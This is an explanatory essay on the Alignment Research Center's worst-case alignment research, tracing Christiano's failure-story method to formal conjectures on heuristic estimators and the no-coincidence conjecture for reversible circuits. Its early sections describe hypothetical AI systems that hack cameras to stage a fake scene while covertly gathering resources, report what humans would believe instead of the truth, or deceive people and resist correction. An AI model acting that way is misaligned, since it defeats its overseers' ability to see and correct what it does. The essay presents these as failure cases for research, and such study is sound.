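# Formal conjectures as tests of success in worst-case AI alignment research

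## How worst-case alignment research decides that a proposal has failed

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Whether a method works usually depends on facts nobody knows in advance: what a large neural network learns in training, how it behaves in situations unlike its training data, and how both change as networks grow. Worst-case alignment researchers look for training methods that would avoid severe misalignment however those facts turn out. They work mostly on paper, proposing a method and then looking, themselves or through colleagues, for a failure story, a concrete account of how the method could lead to a badly misaligned model.

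Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, described this way of working in 2021. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning future machine learning systems. Since 2022 ARC has tried to restate parts of its programme as formal conjectures, meaning mathematical statements precise enough that a proof or a counterexample would settle them. The older, informal method explains why ARC wants such statements.

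### Proposing and refuting

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. One such story is enough for him to drop a proposal, and he would accept only a precisely specified algorithm for which he could not tell one. The failure that worries him most is what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A proposal also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning it works so much worse or costs so much more than ordinary training that developers would pass it over.

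His first example is a simple planner. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after a sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos get high predicted ratings.

In the failure story, the predictive model comes to represent the world better than the human raters understand it. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model's predictions account for but that no human watching the video could see or follow. That influence makes it possible to hack the cameras and feed them a convincing fiction. A fiction can look much better than any future that could really happen, so a search for the best-looking video ends at a plan that covertly gathers resources and stages one. Christiano thought this was fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain,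 but the odds did not matter for his purposes. He saw no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world, so he concluded that human feedback alone could not handle the worst case and kept looking for another approach.

A story about how a proposal fails can itself turn out to be inconsistent. One later proposal searches for a model of the world that people can understand. To challenge it, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and never represents the higher-level facts that people care about. He found this story inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains that computer. But an AI could still reason in concepts alien to people without simulating atoms, which raises the same difficulty, so he counted the proposal as broken.

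ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), turned the routine into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker" and recast the camera problem as a vault that guards a diamond. The builder first proposes training a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions about what is really happening in the vault. The training uses cases that people can label with confidence. The breaker replies that this training could produce a reporter that works out what a human would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. This reporter is always right on the training cases, but when a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that would fool a human viewer, it reports that the diamond is safe.

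For a counterexample to count in the game, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to know this. Either player may leave details vague, as a mathematician does in an informal proof, provided that they could supply the details if pressed. Christiano and colleagues added that if a vague counterexample proved hard to make precise, they would take this as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

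### Where the search stops

One plausible story of how a proposal fails is enough to reject it, but the method has no rule for when researchers have searched enough to accept it. If ten researchers find no such story in a year, their failure may reflect the strength of the proposal or the limits of their search, and they cannot tell how much is due to each. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety. He wrote that, at best, there would be convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing" to find a failure story, but he did not say how many years or whose failure would count.

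Whether a proposal has failed depends on whether a story of its failure is "plausible", which a person has to judge. In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how to tell when a story is compelling enough to send everyone back to designing algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". In a longer exchange with Shah, he explained that he can start from the trivial story, in which the algorithm fails and people die. He then asks what kind of model the training produced, why it did well in training, and why it kills people afterwards. If the details conflict, he backtracks. In principle, a story is plausible only if all of it can be filled in consistently with what he knows, but a model may have billions of parameters, too many to fill in one at a time. So he pushes for more detail a limited number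 of times, and if no contradiction has turned up, he admits that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion.

Shah objected that a critic could use the same story against any proposed algorithm. In the story, developers overlook some circumstance when designing a training algorithm. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, which then occurs. Nobody can name the circumstance, since a designer who could would have dealt with it, but the story is consistent with everything anyone knows. No algorithm can pass unless Christiano has some further standard that excludes this story, and Shah could not tell what that standard was.

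Christiano replied that he starts in roughly the same place but then wants to hear why this particular failure would kill anyone. That requirement rules out the barest version of the story, but whether a fuller version counts is still a matter of personal judgment. Shah presented his objection as a remark about his own ability to use the method, not as an assessment of the method's worth. His objection is still a problem for deciding when a proposal has passed, because two competent people could apply the method to the same proposal and disagree about the result.

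Christiano accepted this for several reasons. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can work through ideas quickly. They can use simple or extreme toy cases, because an algorithm meant for the worst case must work in those too. They also don't have to wait for experiments on systems that do not exist yet. *Eliciting latent knowledge* adds that a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. The drawback, according to the Alignment Research Center's website, is that the approach may entirely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

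These are good reasons for rejecting ideas quickly. They do much less to show that a surviving idea is sound, because that requires ruling out every possible failure story, including those nobody has thought of. When another commenter raised this, Christiano answered that the distinction would matter only once somebody had an algorithm with no known failure story, which he thought was a long way off. At that point, he said, researchers would switch from looking for failure stories to looking for an argument that none can exist.

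### What a formal conjecture offers

An argument of that sort needs exact definitions, and Christiano cited cryptography as a precedent. At the start of modern cryptography, he wrote, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security. Semantic security requires that an encrypted message give an attacker with limited computing power no useful help in learning its contents. Once cryptographers share a definition, they can check whether an alleged attack violates it. Christiano conceded that the alignment problem was still "incredibly imprecise", but he felt that there was a precise problem underneath it that he and others were trying to find.

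Saying that a formal conjecture makes a matter decidable could mean four different things: that the statement has a definite truth value, that someone can prove or refute it, that a machine can check the proof, or that the answer would settle the worry that prompted the statement. Recent mathematics has examples in which some of these are true and others are false.

The twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do, is either true or false whatever anybody believes about it. The claim "There is no plausible story in which this algorithm fails" has no definite truth value until someone defines "plausible". Any properly formal statement has a definite truth value, so two people who disagree about it at least know that one of them is wrong.

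A conjecture can be definitely true or false without anyone being close to a proof. Mathematicians have worked on twin primes since the nineteenth century. From 2014 until the end of August 2026, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Researchers and AI companies then began to lower that figure, and in September the statistician Su Weijie used an AI model to bring it down to 186. Su told Han Yangmei (韩, 2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still far off and that there was a structural obstacle to proving it with the known methods. A statement may also be neither provable nor refutable from the axioms that mathematicians normally use.

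Machine checking has gone much further than most people expected. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the distribution of the primes. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reported that he released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, with no accompanying paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument, so a mathematician can now know that a theorem is true without having followed its proof. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

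Lean verifies that the steps follow from the definitions and assumptions in the code. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. For the Riemann hypothesis, this is a matter of careful reading, because everyone agrees on what the hypothesis says. But when OpenAI released 377 claimed proofs in October 2026, many of them with Lean code, Johan Commelin of the Mathlib Initiative told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that some of the code appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed. Sometimes the original problem is also unclear. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguously worded, and Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta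 Magazine, 2026).

A formal statement is adequate if it captures the informal goal it stands for, and a proof of the statement cannot show that it does. Adequacy is harder for alignment researchers to judge than it was for Bloom, who could start from a sentence that Erdős wrote about numbers. They start from a goal, such as developers finding out if a model is deceiving them, and have no standard mathematical wording to compare a candidate statement with.

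Even in cryptography, a mature field, there can be a wide gap between what is proved and what is secure in practice. In the comments on his post, Christiano guessed that for almost any practical system with a claimed proof of security, someone with a theoretical background could quickly describe attacks that the proof does not rule out, even though the proof may be correct about the attacks its definitions cover. A formal conjecture can be criticized in the same way. Critics look for a story in which the conjecture is true and the algorithm fails anyway, rather than just a story in which the algorithm fails. This is still a search for stories, but it has a fixed target because the wording of the conjecture cannot change during the argument.

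### Arguments that estimate without proving

Proofs about the behaviour of large neural networks are mostly infeasible, because a proof has to rule out every coincidence that could make its conclusion false. ARC has therefore based its formal work on heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical claim credible without proving it.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the idea with twin primes. A random number below some large N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, but if no connection between the two events is known, one can presume they are independent and multiply their probabilities to get 1/(ln N)². That predicts about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N, which grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many. The same reasoning gives the same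 estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic argument is therefore always open to revision if someone notices structure that it left out. For twin primes, all the corrections known so far raise the estimate by about 30 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion that there should be infinitely many.

To formalize this, the paper compares two kinds of program. A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a statement and a set of arguments and always returns a number, its best estimate so far. It takes a set because one argument may undercut another. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six.

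One rejected estimator shows how a formal test can rule out a proposal without anyone having to judge whether a failure story is plausible. The estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds on a quantity, and guesses the midpoint of those bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Then the estimator guesses ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), which adds up to 2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum must be 1, and the estimator fails.

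The list of properties still relied partly on judgement. The paper states two of the six only informally. One is that irrelevant arguments should leave an estimate unchanged, and the other is that the estimator should multiply its guesses for two quantities when no argument gives a reason to connect them. The paper does not define "irrelevant" or "a reason". The authors also wrote that an estimator might satisfy all six properties and still be unreasonable.

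In ARC's programme, the arguments given to an estimator explain a neural network. They are strings that describe structure inside the network, and humans don't need to understand them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as explanation in mathematics rather than natural language. This is attractive because the networks are so large. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem but cannot derive that rate by analysing how the model works. Gradient descent, the automatic adjustment procedure that trains networks, finds such abilities without anyone understanding them. He hopes that it could find the explanations too. An estimator could then use an explanation to predict, for example, whether a model tells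 the truth only during training.

Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He calls the plan "a specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

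The first bet applies the worst-case standard to mathematics. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that explanations can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has one, so a single behaviour without an explanation could block the approach. ARC has stated a version of this idea for circuits as the no-coincidence conjecture. A later proposal, the matching sampling principle, holds that reasoning from a program's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

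Other parts of the programme have only been stated informally. ARC would like to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when hacked cameras show a false scene, and calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's overview of the agenda, nobody has yet turned this goal into a well-defined conjecture.

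## Turning the no-coincidence principle into a statement about circuits

The no-coincidence conjecture started from a question about ordinary mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wanted to know why mathematicians feel sure of some statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples is that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence, with each digit appearing a tenth of the time and each pair of digits a hundredth. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

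Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, defends the belief that π is normal in two steps. First, if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. Second, almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias that showed up clearly within the first million digits, yet 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of one. The first step relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it.

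He illustrates this with the number e^(π√163), which is about 262537412640768743.99999999999925. The fractional parts of numbers built this way are usually spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one within a trillionth of a whole number looks like an outrageous coincidence. But number theorists can write it as a series whose first two terms, 640320³ and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are extremely small. A reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

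Gowers only roughly defines the coincidences he means, as events that were very unlikely beforehand and are very simple to describe. He finds it surprising that six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π, but not surprising enough to demand an explanation. In a thousand random digits, the chance of six equal digits in a row somewhere is a little under 1 per cent, and people would also have noticed many other simple patterns had they appeared. He does not define "simple" exactly, and his only justification for the principle is mathematical experience.

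### Why ARC depends on the principle

The Alignment Research Center notes that proving a lack of structure is infeasible even for things much simpler than neural networks, such as the digits of π or certain cryptographic hash functions. Its heuristic estimators therefore assume no structure until they are given an argument that shows some.

That only works if the arguments exist. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights does, so an estimator that presumes no structure will underestimate the trained network's performance until it receives an argument that explains it. If some networks performed well for no reason, there would be no such argument.

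The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* bases the belief that such explanations exist on a broader one, that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. ARC's researchers had found that some colleagues shared this intuition and others did not, and that it was hard to debate without a formal statement. They formulated their conjecture in 2023, partly to explain more concretely what they believed. They wrote that if the conjecture is false, they may lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable and change research direction.

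A formal version needs a family of objects, a property rare enough to be an outrageous coincidence, and something to stand for a "reason". In all of ARC's drafts, the reason is a string called π (unrelated to the number). A verifier algorithm V reads the object and the string, then accepts or rejects. Every object with the rare property must have a string that makes V accept it, and almost all random objects must have no such string. Without the second requirement, V could accept everything.

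### Counting triangles

ARC began with graphs, which are collections of points with edges joining some of them. Its graphs have three groups of n points each, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. A triangle is three points, one from each group, that are all joined to one another. A typical graph like this has about n^1.5 triangles, give or take about n^0.75.

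ARC considered it an outrageous coincidence for a graph to have at least about n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. This threshold is roughly n^(1 + ε) standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, we wouldn't expect even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many. V had to run in time proportional to the number of edges, because a verifier with more time could count the triangles.

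The researchers proved this version, but for a reason that did not interest them. One proof uses only linear algebra. We write the edges between two of the groups as an n × n table of 0s and 1s and subtract the average value from every entry. In a random graph, multiplying a vector by this table lengthens it by a factor of at most about n^0.25. If all three tables stay within that limit, the graph cannot have many more than n^1.75 triangles. So in any graph with a large excess, one of the tables must lengthen some vector by more than the limit, and π can be that vector. V multiplies π by that table, measures how much longer it gets, and accepts.

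Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are calculated from tables of numbers and which no known algorithm can compute efficiently for large tables. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to produce an interesting principle. This was an informal judgement about what the principle should cover. The theorem was true and had the right form, but ARC set it aside because it gave little reason to think that more complicated objects, such as neural networks, also have explanations.

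### Two drafts about ordinary circuits

The researchers turned to Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that take in bits and output bits. Many mathematical propositions can be stated as claims about circuits. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A circuit can check whether p + q = 2k and whether a × b differs from both p and q, and the conjecture is then a claim about when this circuit outputs 1.

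In their first draft about circuits, C takes n bits and returns one bit, and the coincidence is that C returns 1 on every input. For a function whose outputs are independent coin tosses, the chance of this is 2^(−2^n). But random circuits do not behave like random functions. Under some of the most natural ways of drawing a circuit at random, such as stacking many layers of gates, most circuits ignore their input and always return 0 or always return 1, so the property is not surprising. The statement also requires V to be able to accept every circuit with the property while accepting at most 1 per cent of random circuits. This is impossible if more than 1 per cent of random circuits have the property, so the statement is then false for a reason unrelated to explanations.

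If someone found a way of sampling circuits that avoided this, the statement would be true for an equally irrelevant reason. V could run C on seven inputs, ignoring π, and accept if C returned 1 each time. A circuit that always returns 1 would pass, while one that behaves like a random function would pass with a chance of only 1 in 128. Such a statement is trivialized, meaning that it is true or false for a reason unrelated to the idea it was meant to express.

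The next draft stops V from succeeding by testing inputs. C takes 2n bits and returns n bits, and the coincidence is that it never returns all zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs and only 2^n possible outputs, so a random function would return all zeros for about 2^n inputs. Each input has only a 2^(−n) chance of being one of them, so when n is large, a verifier that tests a few thousand inputs will almost certainly see no all-zero output, whether or not the circuit has the property. But random circuits still do not behave like random functions. A circuit that returns the same string for every input has the property unless that string is all zeros, so having the property need not be an outrageous coincidence.

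### The final wording

ARC's remedy was to use reversible circuits. A gate is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs, so one can recover the input from the output. A circuit built entirely from reversible gates is also reversible. It cannot give the same output for every input, because it only rearranges the possible strings of bits.

In the final version, C is a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a polynomial-time algorithm V exists such that:

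- for every circuit C that has P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means that the running time of V and the length of π grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. This prevents V from checking all 2^(2n) relevant inputs of a circuit of ordinary size. ARC suspects that the conjecture would still hold if π had to be much shorter, with a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size.

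The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines a random circuit as one with n² layers of n gates each. Each gate acts on three bits, and every bit passes through exactly one gate per layer, assigned at random. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. ARC thinks these details probably do not matter much if the circuit is deep enough to mix the bits well.

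The choice of gates can matter, though. One reader considered circuits built only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. Such a circuit always maps the all-zeros string to itself, so it never has P. V could then reject every circuit, and the conjecture would be trivially true.

Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that do not have P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits do not affect whether the output ends in zeros, so only 2^n cases are left, each with a 2^(−n) chance of ending in zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must be able to accept every circuit of this kind that has P, but nothing visible distinguishes these from the ones without P. ARC therefore expects the untouched bits to be enough for V to accept, even though V will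 then often accept a circuit without P.

This leniency is why the conjecture includes the 99% figure. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers do not believe. They chose exactly 99% for convenience, to avoid working out how the permitted share of errors should depend on n, the length of π or the running time of V.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post, applies the 99% only to random circuits for which P is false. It shows that, under an extra assumption, one can replace 99% with any fixed percentage below 100, although the bounds on V's running time and the length of π grow with the percentage. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that counting all random circuits is equivalent to counting only those for which P is false, provided that a vanishingly small fraction of random circuits satisfy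 P, which he thought very likely. Otherwise, he wrote, P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

### How unlikely the property is

ARC estimates the chance that a random circuit has P by treating the circuit as a random permutation, meaning a rearrangement of all 3n-bit strings, with every rearrangement equally likely.

1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, which can take any values, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs.
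2. The output for any one of them ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), and avoids doing so with probability 1 − 2^(−n).
3. The outputs are nearly independent, so the chance that all of them avoid it is about (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)).
4. For large m, (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e. Setting m = 2^n turns the expression in step 3 into ((1 − 1/m)^m)^m, which is about e^(−m), or e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, each circuit has 60 input bits, and 2^20 is 1,048,576. The chance is therefore e^(−1,048,576), or about 10^(−455,391).

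With ARC's definition of "random", a circuit for n = 20 has 400 layers of 20 gates, or 8,000 gates with 40,320 possibilities each. There are at most 60! ways to assign the bits to gates in each layer, so there are at most about 10^(69,612) circuits. If each had a 10^(−455,391) chance of having P, the expected number with P would be around 10^(−385,779), so one would not expect any circuit to have P by luck. By this count, the expected number first falls below one at n = 17, and it keeps shrinking as n grows because 2^n eventually outgrows any fixed power of n.

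Yet circuits with P do exist. A circuit that negates every bit has P for an obvious reason: it turns an input that ends in n zeros into an output that ends in n ones. For n = 20, filling the first layer with gates that flip all three of their bits and the other 399 layers with gates that do nothing produces such a circuit. The chance of drawing exactly those gates is about 10^(−36,844), which is far larger than 10^(−455,391), so the calculation greatly underestimates how often a random circuit has P. It leaves out circuits that have the property because of their structure, and the conjecture is that V can recognise some such structure in every circuit that has P. Eric Neyman, also at ARC, reported that when the researchers picked a small reversible circuit at random from those with P, it was immediately evident why it had the property.

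Comparing the chance of P with the number of circuits also replaces Gowers's requirement that a coincidence be simple to describe. Some readers objected that many facts about computation, such as a program stopping after exactly 100 steps, have no explanation beyond the computation itself. ARC answered that such facts are not unlikely enough to need a reason. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, we should expect about ten of them to occur. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is so unlikely that we would not expect to find even one among all the possibilities. ARC chose P to be so unlikely that no circuit of ordinary size should have it by chance.

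Circuits with more than about 2^n gates are so numerous that some have P by chance. They do not contradict the conjecture, because V's time limit grows with the size of the circuit and, for circuits this large, is long enough to test all 2^(2n) inputs.

The weakest step is treating a random circuit as a random permutation. In 1996, Gowers began to study how closely random reversible circuits resemble random permutations. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proved that for certain fixed layouts of gates, the outputs for any small set of inputs are jointly almost as random as under a random permutation. The result for pairs of inputs is enough to show that P is rare for such circuits. The number of inputs that break P then has an average of about 2^n and a standard deviation of about 2^(n/2), so a standard inequality limits the chance that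 it is zero to about 2^(−n). For n = 20 that is about one in a million, which easily satisfies the 99% clause but is far larger than 10^(−455,391).

ARC also cites a stronger but unproven claim, that no efficient algorithm can tell a random reversible circuit from a random permutation by looking at inputs and outputs. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) shows that this claim would follow from a 2005 conjecture for circuits with a depth roughly proportional to the number of bits. The conjecture is that a permutation built from reversible gates passes every efficient test if its outputs for any four inputs look random enough.

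### A version for neural networks

Circuits are only a stand-in for the neural networks that ARC wants to explain. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) therefore restates the conjecture for networks with random weights. The paper first works out when such networks behave like random functions, using an approximation that holds for very wide networks. This depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. Outputs for different inputs become nearly independent only if this function averages to zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Tanh meets this condition, but the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. As a ReLU network gets deeper, its outputs for different inputs become more alike, much as ARC's ordinary circuits tended to become constant.

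Dunbar and Aaronson's version uses a tanh network with n inputs and n outputs. The rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an all-negative output. The rest of the wording follows ARC's. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the statement is true.

But by the same arithmetic as before, this property is not rare. Each of the 2^n inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n). If the outputs were independent, the chance that none of them was all negative would be about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V would then have to be able to accept more than a third of random networks, which would violate the 99% clause, so the statement as worded would be false whether or not networks have explanations. ARC's version avoids this problem because it has 2^(2n) inputs, each with the same 2^(−n) chance. One could repair the network version similarly by requiring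 that the first n/2 output numbers never all be negative, a property that would have a chance of about e^(−2^(n/2)).

### Who decides whether the wording is right

ARC rejected the triangle version although it was true, and it rejected the drafts about ordinary circuits because they could turn out true or false for the wrong reasons. Each time, it compared the statement with its informal understanding of Gowers's principle and gave the principle priority. It treats the final wording the same way, saying that it is "not wedded to our particular formulation" and would want to revise the conjecture if a clever verifier trivialized it by testing inputs. If someone refuted the conjecture, ARC would first ask whether the refutation had anything to do with explanations. It considers an unsatisfying proof more likely than an unsatisfying refutation.

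This weakens the advantage of a fixed wording, because ARC can replace the statement after a result that seems to miss the point. Doing so is reasonable, since the earlier drafts had real faults, but it means that resolving the conjecture cannot by itself show whether ARC's view of explanations is right.

The conjecture requires of π only that V accept it, and does not use the words "reason" or "structure". ARC acknowledges that some verifier might satisfy both conditions with strings that cannot naturally be interpreted as describing a circuit's structure. One reader asked for a more direct measure of structure to connect the informal idea with the 99% clause, but ARC has not added one. If someone proves the conjecture by constructing V, people will still have to judge whether the strings it accepts are explanations.

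## Whether the circuit conjecture can be proved or refuted

ARC's conjecture may be impossible to prove or refute. How hard it would be to settle depends on whether NP and coNP, two classes of yes-or-no questions, are the same class.

### Certificates for yes and for no

A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a string that a fast algorithm can check. One example is whether a circuit C, which reads n bits and outputs one bit, outputs 1 on at least one input. Any such input is a certificate, because one can check it by running C. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. Whether C outputs 0 on every input is in coNP, since a single input that gives 1 proves that the answer is no. When the answer is yes, one can prove it by listing the outputs for all 2^n inputs, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short. If NP and coNP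 were the same class, short certificates would exist for both answers, but most complexity theorists think the classes are different.

Whether a reversible circuit has ARC's property P is a coNP question. A single input that ends in n zeros, and whose output does too, certifies that the circuit lacks P. The Alignment Research Center also shows that the question is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other question in coNP. The argument converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one:

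1. Start with any circuit C that takes n bits and returns one.
2. Build a circuit C′ on 3n bits, divided into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. C′ never changes x or y. It leaves z alone if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0.
3. C′ is reversible, because running it twice restores the input.
4. If the input ends in n zeros, z is all zeros. The output then ends in n zeros if C(x) = 1 and in n ones if C(x) = 0.
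5. So C′ has P exactly when C outputs 0 on every input.

In the last step of the construction, C′ has P exactly when no input makes C output 1, and the hardness claim depends on this. ARC's footnote mistakenly states the reverse, that C′ has P exactly when some input makes C output 1.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers think is false. V could then never accept a circuit without P, so any string π that made V accept would certify that the circuit has P. By the conversion above, every "yes" answer to a coNP question would have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such certificates exist and V can check them. The researchers believe their own conjecture only because it lets V make some mistakes.

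### What the 1 per cent allows

If V only has to reject 99% of random circuits, it no longer has to determine whether a circuit has P. For example, deciding which of the circuits C′ have P is as hard as any problem in coNP, but the C′ are easy to distinguish from random circuits because they all leave their first 2n bits unchanged. V can run a circuit once, on a string of 3n ones, and accept if the first 2n output bits are all ones. Every C′ passes this test, whether or not it has P. A random circuit passes with probability 2^(−2n), which is about one in a trillion for n = 20 and far below the 1% allowed.

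Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center illustrated the general point with random strings of bits. A very long random string almost certainly has between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent zeros and no long stretch of alternating 0s and 1s. Because so few strings break these rules, V can treat any that do as suspicious. He suggested that V could similarly start by counting the gates of each type.

A random circuit for n = 20 has 8,000 gates, each equally likely to be any of 40,320 types. Only one type does nothing, so a circuit contains about 0.2 such gates on average. Fewer than one in a trillion random circuits would contain ten or more, so V could accept any circuit with at least ten. It would then accept the circuit that negates every bit in its first layer and does nothing in the other 399 layers.

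But idle gates are not why that circuit has P, so V would accept it for being odd, without any information about why it has P. Neyman's intuition is that as the percentage approaches 100%, V can accept fewer circuits merely for looking odd, and has to check whether the oddity is of a kind that could produce P. The percentage therefore affects how much π has to explain, yet Neyman called 99% "a kind-of lazy way to sidestep" such questions. He suspects that one could replace 99% with all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits, and that any figure below 100% would work if π could be longer, or V slower, as the permitted share of errors shrank.

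### A verifier that nobody can prove correct

ARC expects that the conjecture, even if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could prove or refute it from them. A proof would have to rule out any circuit that has P by luck, with no structure for V to recognise. ARC estimates that such luck is incredibly unlikely, but that does not prove it never happens. A computer could in principle check any one circuit by trying all 2^(2n) relevant inputs, but ARC doubts that there is an argument covering all the infinitely many circuits at once.

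The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still thinks it is realistic to find a specific V that probably satisfies the conjecture. This V would check heuristic arguments as a proof checker checks proofs, and π would be an argument written in a formal language that V can read. Finding this V would matter more to ARC's programme than proving that some V exists, because an estimator needs an actual language for its arguments.

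A claim about a specific V, with a stated limit on the length of π, is also easier to attack than the conjecture. It would be refuted by a single circuit that has P but for which no π within the limit makes V accept. Checking such a counterexample takes a finite, though possibly enormous, computation and no judgement about what is plausible. If nobody found one, people would be trusting V because attempts to break it had failed. Christiano expected to trust an alignment algorithm for much the same reason, after some years of failed attempts to find a failure story. With the formal version, researchers would know what counts as a failure but still not how long to search for one.

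### What a refutation would take

In the comments on ARC's post, one reader argued that nobody could prove a counterexample to the conjecture. The conjecture leaves open which polynomial limits the length of π, so a single circuit cannot refute it. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that have P but need strings π that grow faster than any polynomial. To prove that the family is a counterexample, somebody would have to prove that all its members have P. But that proof would have a fixed length, so it could serve as π for every member, with a short note identifying the circuit. A verifier that checks formal proofs would accept it, so the family would not be a counterexample.

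Neyman replied that this covers only constructive refutations. Someone might prove that every V misses some circuit that has P, without identifying the circuit. Mathematicians often argue this way. For example, there are far more functions on n bits than small circuits, which proves that some functions have no small circuit without showing which ones.

The reader's argument also assumes that V can quickly check whether a circuit belongs to the family. Suppose we fix V and define the family by taking, for each size, the first circuit in some standard order that has P but that V misses. Every member has P by definition, but confirming that a circuit is the first such circuit of its size could take exponentially long, so the definition does not supply a usable π.

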